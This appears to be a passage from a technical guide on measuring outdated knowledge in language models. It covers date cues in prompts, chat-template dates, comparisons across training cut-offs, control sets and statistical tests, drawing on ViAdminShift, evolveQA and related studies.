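Naming the change is a stronger cue than stating the date, but it can help a model guess the answer. MiniMax-M3, which didn't pass the test for knowing the reform, rose from 0 to 43% when the question mentioned the reorganisation, probably because it guessed a plausible neighbour for the merged province. With only a date, it and two similar models stayed between 1 and 8%. A date is therefore the better test of knowledge, though with a model like Haiku 5.5 it may miss facts that a more specific question would elicit.

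Adding a date can also make a model answer as if something had changed when it had not. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed wards in a neighbouring province even though the wards' own province had kept its name, which lowered their scores on those questions by 18 to 21 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 22 points on wards that had kept their names. A test that adds the date only to questions about changed facts would miss these losses, so the control questions need the same date.

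Some of the effect of stating the date has nothing to do with time. On addresses that included the old province, a prefix with no relevant content raised the share of replies in which Opus 5.5 named the new province first from 65% to 92%. On addresses without the province, a meaningless prefix added at most 8 points for any model, but "currently" worked as well as a date for Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. An evaluator can check whether a prefix alone changes the answers by trying a meaningless one on a sample of questions.

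### Position and reasoning

Phan and Nguyen then changed where the date appeared in the prompt, using 80 addresses that omitted the old province. The table shows how often the models gave only the old province.

| Date in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| "Today is..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer-30B |
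| "As of..." in the question | 10–86%, except Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1%) | 0% for seven of eight models, 31% for Muse-Glimmer-30B |

The position of the date matters even when the wording stays the same. Moving the "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question reduced old-only answers by 14 to 76 points in six of eight models. The "as of" wording did worse as a system-prompt instruction, where it helped only three models and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse by 12 points. The researchers suggest that a date in the system prompt may tell the model what day it is, while a date in the question specifies the period the question is about. The findings on verb tense fit this idea, since a model can give the stated year when asked and still behave as if it were another year.

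Reasoning helps a model use a date, but it doesn't remove the preference for the old answer. With reasoning on, Haiku 5.5 went from 20% to 94% on the dated questions. On plain questions, reasoning lowered Sonnet 5.5's score from 51% to 9%, partly because the model then often named both provinces, with the old one first.

Access to the date doesn't help much either. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool that returns the date but didn't tell them to use it, and five never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time. With reasoning off, 69 to 99% of the answers gave only the old province even when the date was in the conversation, as a tool result or in an earlier message.

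Phan and Nguyen designed the comparisons of position and reasoning after seeing earlier results, and each cell of the table comes from a single run. The 80 wards belong to only 24 old provinces, so differences under about 20 points could be due to chance. For most models, the difference between putting the date in the system prompt and putting it in the question is much larger than 20 points, but the ranking of individual models is less certain.

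### Asking about an earlier date

A dated question can also be about a time before a change, when the old answer is correct. When the question included "as of January 2025", nine of eleven models gave only the old province in 88 to 100% of their answers. GPT-6-Luna and Tencent's HY4 did so in 45 to 46%. This matters for a test with a past reference date, because a model may have learned about later changes and fail to ignore them.

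Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested this on 900 historical events that the model Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They told the model to assume that its knowledge ended in a given year, from the year of the event to nine years earlier, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The right answer was always no. The model answered 67% of the questions correctly when the assumed cut-off was the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. Its accuracy rose to between 89 and 91% when it had to restate its cut-off in a sentence and list relevant facts with their years before answering.

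This is a harsher test than asking who held an office in 2021, since the model has to deny information it learned in training. But it shows that an assumed date does not reliably keep the model from using later information. It is safer to put the date in the question and count how often the model gives one of the later answers.

### Dates that nobody chose

A prompt may contain a date even if the evaluator never wrote one. Chat models come with a chat template, code that formats the messages into the text the model receives. Many templates insert the current date into the system prompt, so the prompt for the same test changes every day.

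Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured how much the date in the prompt matters on tasks whose answers don't depend on it: general-knowledge questions, school mathematics, following instructions and writing code. They tested six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on 96 items from each of the four sets, using nine plausible dates between 2024 and 2026. They kept everything else fixed, and a repeat run with the same date gave identical output.

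Changing the prompt's date from one plausible date to another switched a median of 6.6% of the items between right and wrong. The average ranged from 2.7% for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model to 15.9% for SmolLM3-3B. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of the items. Changing the number of questions the model processes at once switched about as many items as changing the date. Unlike the date, that number stays the same until someone changes it.

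Most of the switches canceled out, so the median change in accuracy was only 2.3 points. In evolveQA, adding a date changed accuracy by 1.8 points on average, up or down, which is about as much as an irrelevant date changed it in these tests. The models and sample sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the individual changes in evolveQA were noise.

Cancelling doesn't help when an evaluator compares answers question by question, as when checking whether a model that gave an outdated open-ended answer then picked the right multiple-choice option. If the two formats run on different days, the date may cause some of the mismatches between them. In a set of 500 questions, 6.6% would be 33 questions.

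The effect can be much larger when the answers do depend on the date. Muse-Glimmer-30B, whose template supplies the date, named only the new province in 55% of its replies to plain questions. Without that part of the template, this share fell to 9%, and 89% of the replies named only the old province. A comparison of Muse-Glimmer with a model whose template has no date would mostly measure the effect of the templates.

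Companies that host models may add a date too. Phan and Nguyen reached GPT-5.5 through a reseller and asked it for today's date seven times without giving it the date. It answered correctly every time.

Evaluators rarely control the date in the prompt. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation tools, the programs that run benchmarks and compute scores, and none fixed the date by default. They also examined 16 published papers that used models with a template that inserts the date. None of the papers reported the date, although 10 reported their setting for output randomness.

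### What to fix and record

For a staleness test, these settings should stay the same across all questions, formats and repeat runs of a model:

- **The date in the question.** Ask every question both plain and with "as of" plus the reference date, and do the same for the control set. The reference date must not fall before the latest change in the key.
- **The date in the template.** Set it by hand if the template allows this, as some of Meta's Llama templates do, or else replace the system prompt. To measure what the weights contain, leave the date out where possible. To measure what users get, include the date their product would show, in the same place.
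- **The system prompt.** Even a line that only tells the model to be a helpful assistant can matter. In ViAdminShift, adding one moved single results by up to 45 points.
- **Reasoning.** Keep it on or off throughout, or run both and report them separately.
- **Technical settings.** These include the randomness of the output, the software version and the number of questions processed at once.

The record of each run should contain:

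- **The full text the model received**, after the template has added its parts. A hosted service may not show this, so ask the model for today's date several times without giving one, and save the replies.
- **The day of the run, the provider and the exact model name**, because a company can change a model without changing its name.
- **Whether the model actually reasoned.** Phan and Nguyen asked the reseller to turn reasoning off, but GPT-6 and several other models still reasoned on 79 to 100% of the questions. The number of tokens the service reports can reveal this if it far exceeds the length of the visible answer.
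- **Every reply, including those from repeat runs.** When Phan and Nguyen ran four models three times, overall rates varied by up to 10 points. For Sonnet 5.5 on the plain questions, only 56% of the items got the same label in all three runs.

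## Comparing models with different cut-off dates

In evolveQA, Claude 3 Haiku correctly answered 68 of its 427 open-ended Amazon questions (15.9%), and Gemma 3 4B answered 67 of its 550 (12.2%). Gemma got more questions because Nakshatri and colleagues ask each model only about facts that changed before its stated cut-off, and Gemma's cut-off is a year later. If Gemma missed all 123 additional questions, it scored 15.7% on the other 427, almost the same as Haiku. If it did equally well on both groups, it scored 12.2% on those 427, which is 3.7 points below Haiku. The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

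### What changes with the cut-off

evolveQA has 717 questions for a cut-off of August 2023 and 922 for a cut-off of August 2024. The 205 additional questions concern facts that first changed during those twelve months. The mix of sources is nearly the same, with Amazon supplying 60% of the questions at both dates, so the two sets differ mainly in how recent the changes are. Questions about recent changes are probably harder, because little text about those changes existed when the training data ended.

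The correct answer to a shared question can also change with the reference date, as it does for the Kendra question. A later date makes the list of replaced answers longer, so a newer model's outdated response rate can rise simply because more of its wrong replies match an old answer. Nakshatri and colleagues don't report how many of the 717 questions had a new correct answer by August 2024.

Different cut-off dates distort comparisons only slightly when the dates are close. GPT-5-mini got 149 of 503 Amazon questions right, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a stated cut-off one month earlier, got 131 of 486. Even if GPT-5-mini got all 17 additional questions right, it would still have 132 of the shared 486. Its lead on the shared questions is therefore between 0.2 and 3.7 points, provided that none of their answers changed in that month. Models with the same stated cut-off, such as the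 two Gemma 3 and two Llama 4 models, get identical open-ended questions, although the stated dates can be months off.

### An invented example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose models A and B have cut-off dates of August 2023 and August 2024. A gets 100 questions, and B gets the same 100 plus 30 about facts that first changed after A's cut-off. The correct answers to 20 of the shared questions changed between the two dates.

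| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, same correct answer at both dates | 24 of 80 (30%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Shared, new correct answer by August 2024 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Asked only of model B | – | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| All | 30 of 100 (30%) | 35 of 130 (27%) |

Model A leads by 3 points overall, but Model B leads by 5 on the 80 questions whose correct answer is the same for both models. Model B trails overall because 50 of its 130 questions test changes from the last year before its cut-off.

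To compare models with different cut-off dates fairly, an evaluator can keep only questions whose answer stayed the same from the earliest cut-off to the latest. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle documents that conflict with what they know, includes a shared group of 1,827 such questions. They concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported cut-offs of all five models that answered them. The evaluators also asked each question without documents to find out what each model could answer, instead of inferring it from the dates.

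A shared subset, though, leaves out the most recent changes, which may matter most. It also doesn't make the conditions equal, because B's training data includes another year of text that could repeat the same 80 answers. B's lead could come from that extra text rather than from better handling of old and new versions of a fact.

### Each model's cut-off or one calendar date

A key with one calendar date for all models also counts the age of the training data, which a key fitted to each model's cut-off leaves out. The two scores are roughly related as follows:

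$$\text{score at the calendar date} \approx \text{score at the cut-off} \times (1 - s)$$

Here *s* is the share of the facts that have changed since the model's cut-off. The formula assumes that the model knows those facts about as well as the others and can't guess the new answers. Suppose an older model scores 40% at its own cut-off and a quarter of the facts have changed since. Its score at the calendar date is about 30%. A newer model that scores 35% at its own cut-off, with a tenth of the facts changed since, gets 31.5%. The newer model is therefore right slightly more often today, even though the older one scored higher at its own cut-off.

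The share *s* can differ greatly between models. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) tested models on 11,888 question-answer pairs from sources in five languages. Pairs that were dated after a model's cut-off and that it answered incorrectly without documents made up 43% of the test for GPT-4o (cut-off September 2023) and 8% for GPT-5.5 (cut-off December 2025). These errors alone limit accuracy without documents to 57% for GPT-4o and 92% for GPT-5.5, however well each model learned from its training text.

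Scoring answers as of a past calendar date creates the opposite problem, since a newer model may lose marks for giving more recent answers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that newer models are more exposed to this, but their figures only partly support that. Among the four Llama models they tested, the oldest had the highest average share of up-to-date answers that the old key marked wrong (12.1%), and the newest had the lowest (9.7%). The newest is also the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, so it may know less.

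Someone choosing a model to answer questions without search needs its score at today's date, while someone who wants to know whether a new training method reduces stale answers needs each model's score at its own cut-off, on the shared questions. If an evaluator publishes both scores, the gap between them shows roughly how much of the error comes from age.

### What a control set adds

A score of 30% on changing facts could mean that a model handles change badly or that it knows little about the subject. A control set of comparable questions about facts that didn't change helps to separate the two. To build theirs, Nakshatri and colleagues removed all documents tied to the four topics with the most conflicting answers from the document collections, along with every document used for an evolveQA question. They then sampled about 1,200 of the remaining documents and generated questions about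 fixed facts in them. The control set also grows with later cut-off dates, from 1,032 questions to 1,220.

The table compares open-ended scores on the Amazon notices.

| Model | Unchanged facts | Changing facts | Drop in points | Drop in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.40% | 29.62% | 26 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 46.39% | 26.95% | 19 | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.84% | 15.93% | 18 | 53% |
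| Llama 4 Scout | 31.78% | 17.09% | 15 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.33% | 14.44% | 6 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.83% | 12.18% | 7 | 35% |

Comparing models by how many points they lose on changing facts can be misleading, because a model that scores low on the control questions has few points to lose. GPT-5-mini loses far more points than Gemma 3 4B, but Gemma answers only 19% of the control questions correctly, so it could not lose more than 19 points even if it missed every changing fact. On the Azure updates, Llama 3.1 8B even scored slightly higher on changing facts (17.6%) than on unchanged ones (16.9%), which is not good evidence that its knowledge is up to date.

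The proportional drop accounts for this. If the two sets are equally hard apart from the change, it estimates the share of otherwise correct answers that a model loses because the facts changed. GPT-5-mini loses about half and Gemma about a third. Claude 3 Haiku has the largest drop of the twelve models.

The proportional drop is less certain for a weak model because it divides by a small number. With the published sample sizes, GPT-5-mini's proportional drop is 47%, with a 95% interval of about 38 to 54%, and Gemma's is 35%, with an interval of about 15 to 51%. The 19-point difference between their absolute drops is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between their proportional drops could easily be, so the data don't show that the stronger model handles change worse.

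All these comparisons assume that the control questions are a fair match, and there are reasons to doubt it:

- The control facts come from different topics, because the four topics with the most conflicts are missing. They may be easier or harder for reasons that have nothing to do with change.
- Nakshatri and colleagues can't say how many of the control facts really stayed the same, since no complete list of changes exists. A control fact that did change makes the control score too low and hides part of the drop.
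- On the Azure updates, seven of the twelve models had a higher multiple-choice score on changing facts than on unchanged ones. If the questions matched well, change should not make them easier.
- On the Amazon yes/no pairs, Gemma 3 4B got 36% of the changing facts right and 26% of the unchanged ones. Its habit of saying yes seems to affect the two sets differently.

Each changing question would be better paired with a control question of the same type, about the same service and with a similar amount of coverage. For Kendra, a question about the number of regions could be paired with one about a limit that Amazon has never changed.

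### Other ways to build a control

Kim and colleagues took the control questions for EvolvingQA from Wikipedia articles that nobody edited between February and August 2023. The 49,504 questions stay the same at every date, so they can be used to test whether an update damages older knowledge. The starting model gave the exact answer to 5.17% of them. After monthly training on changed articles, with all weights trainable, it scored 3.11% in August, a loss of about two-fifths. Two methods that froze part of the model scored 4.37% and 4.45%. The scores are low, but with so many questions a 2-point fall can't be sampling error. Some of the correct answers may have changed, however, because editors sometimes leave a page alone after it goes out of date.

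ViAdminShift has a natural control, since the Vietnamese reform left some places untouched. Phan and Nguyen sort their ward questions by whether the reform merged the province and whether it changed the ward:

| | Ward unchanged | Ward changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Province not merged** | Mù Cả is still a commune in Lai Châu | The ward has a new name or new borders, in the same province |
| **Province merged** | Ngọc Long keeps its name but is now in Tuyên Quang, not Hà Giang | Lạc An in Bình Dương is now part of Thường Tân in Ho Chi Minh City |

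Seven small models that don't know about the reform answered 73 to 91% of the questions correctly when neither had changed. When both had, they answered 0 to 1% correctly and gave the old answer 88 to 95% of the time. This contrast is weaker evidence of staleness than it looks, because every question in the unchanged control group names the place it asks about, so a model can score by repeating the name without knowing any geography. The two mixed groups, where only one had changed, are harder to interpret because more than half of their questions ask for a name that did not change.

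This control also detects models that overcorrect. On the question types that Phan and Nguyen checked, Claude Haiku 5.5's score for places where nothing had changed fell from 99% to 33% when the question mentioned the reform.

The four older models that Li and colleagues compared with GPT-6 Astra control for the possibility that questions about recent months are harder. All four are Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released before the months in question. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 46.8 points from the first four months of its window to the last four, while the older models' fell by 3.3 on average, a difference of 43.5 points (95% interval 39.2 to 47.7). Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and the older models' by 3.9, so more than a third of Gemini's fall might be unrelated to its knowledge cut-off.

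The older models already scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. Those scores can show that recent questions became harder to guess, but they are a weaker check on whether the facts became harder to learn, for example because the press covered them less.

### Grouping facts by the age of the change

Two models can be equally good at every kind of question and still get different scores if recent changes make up a larger share of one model's test. Suppose both correctly answer 15% of questions about changes from the last year before their cut-off and 40% of questions about older changes. If recent changes make up 20% of one model's questions and 50% of the other's, the models score 35% and 27.5%.

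An evaluator can correct for different cut-off dates by recording, for each question, the time between the answer's last change before the model's cut-off and the cut-off. A fact that changed in March 2023 is five months old for a model with an August 2023 cut-off and seventeen months old for one with an August 2024 cut-off. The evaluator then calculates a score for each age group, such as under six months, six to twelve months, one to two years and over two years. If a single score is needed, it should weight the age groups the same way for every model.

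Hossain and colleagues grouped changes of office-holder by year and counted conflicts, cases where a model gave the new name only when the question included a date. In three of the four models, those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Only Llama-3.1-8B still had a substantial rate for changes from 2022 to 2024, which fits its later cut-off.

A peak in the middle makes sense. After an old change, the new holder has had years of coverage, and the model is more likely to give the new name without help. A change just before the cut-off may have left so little text that the model never learned the new name, so the record doesn't count as a conflict. In between, the model has learned both names but has seen more of the old one. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a stated cut-off of December 2023, the peak covers changes two to four years old. Hossain and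 colleagues treat the pattern only as an association, and the changes of 2020 and 2021 may simply have involved better-known people.

If a score counts only conflicts, a model can look better because its test contains many changes too recent for it to have learned. The score for each age group should therefore include the share of new answers the model doesn't seem to know at all.

### How much of a score is chance

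A question set is a sample of the questions someone could have written, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Gemma 3 27B answered 39.05% of the 169 outbreak questions correctly, or 66 questions. The formula gives

$$0.3905 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3905 \times 0.6095}{169}} = 0.3905 \pm 0.074$$

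The interval runs from about 32% to 46%, and six of the other eleven models score within it. On the 550 Amazon questions, the same model's interval extends only about 3.5 points either way.

The real uncertainty is usually larger because questions are not independent. evolveQA has more than one question about Kendra, and a model that has read little about Kendra will tend to miss them all. Phan and Nguyen estimate that such grouping doubles the variance in their data, so 80 wards carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. When they calculated intervals by province instead of by ward, ten effects of adding a date or mentioning the reform were no longer established. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, Gemma's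 7 points would become 12 to 18.

One way to account for related questions is to resample whole groups, such as all the questions about one cloud service or one virus, and measure how much the score varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, does this. Answers from repeated runs of the same question also belong in one group, because treating them as separate questions makes the confidence interval too narrow.

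### Testing shared questions in pairs

Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends using this overlap, which reduces the error of the difference:

$$\text{SE}(A-B)^2 = \text{SE}(A)^2 + \text{SE}(B)^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

SE is the standard error, and Cov measures how much the two scores would rise and fall together if the questions were different. The more often the models are right on the same questions, the larger Cov is and the smaller the standard error of the difference between their scores.

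For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test applies the same idea. It ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong and counts only those on which they disagree. Let *b* be the number that only model B gets right, and *c* the number that only model A gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

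$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

with a maximum of 1 when *b* and *c* are equal.

In the invented example, B was right on 28 of the 80 comparable questions and A on 24. Suppose only B was right on 9 of them and only A on 5. The formula gives a probability of 0.42, so a difference this large would be common between two equally good models. The reversal in the table shows that the original ranking isn't reliable, but it doesn't show that B is better. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, only B would be right on 90 and only A on 50, and the probability would be below 0.001.

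A few changed answers can be enough to show a difference between two models or conditions if they all change in the same direction. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested one model, Qwen3, in two conditions, with all the facts supplied in the prompt. When the prompt included an outdated version of a fact instead of an unrelated one, Qwen3 missed 9 of 74 questions that it had answered correctly before, and none of its wrong answers became correct. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.0039.

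Published scores sometimes allow a paired test even without the individual answers. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini have the same stated cut-off and answered the same 503 Amazon questions, with 149 and 115 right. The difference is 34 however many questions both models got right, so the evidence for GPT-5-mini is weakest if they were never right on the same question. They would then disagree on 264 questions, split 149 to 115, and a gap at least this large would have a probability of about 0.04 if the models were equally accurate. With any realistic overlap, the probability is smaller. GPT-5-mini's lead on these questions is therefore unlikely to be chance, though the test does not account for the grouping of questions or the noise of a single run.

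Twelve models make 66 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about three pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level by chance. Holm's correction, which evalci applies automatically, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/66, the next with 0.05/65 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

### How many questions are enough

The number of shared questions depends on the gap the evaluator wants to detect, δ, and on the share of questions on which the models disagree, *d*. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% threshold, a good approximation is

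$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84\, d}{\delta^2}$$

| Gap to detect | Models disagree on 20% | On 30% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 160 | 235 | 315 |
| 5 points | 630 | 940 | 1,250 |
| 3 points | 1,740 | 2,610 | 3,480 |

If two models score 25% and 30% and their results are independent, exactly one of them will be right on 40% of the questions. Real models' results overlap more, so 30% is a reasonable guess for this share before a pilot test. About 950 shared questions with the same correct answers would then be enough to detect a 5-point gap, or about 1,900 if grouping doubles the variance, as in ViAdminShift. If the 950 questions were split evenly into four age groups, only gaps of about 10 points or more would be detectable within each group.

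evolveQA has at most 717 questions in common for all twelve models, and fewer once those with a changed answer are gone. At 30% disagreement, 717 questions can reliably detect gaps of about 6 points, or 8 if grouping doubles the variance. The 136 outbreak questions among them can detect only gaps of about 13 points, even without grouping.

Comparing two models' drops from a control set takes more data, because all four scores have errors. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real difference as large as the one between GPT-5-mini's 47% drop and Gemma 3 4B's 35%, an evaluator would need about five times as many questions of both kinds. This estimate treats the models' answers as independent, and pairing the questions would reduce the number needed somewhat.
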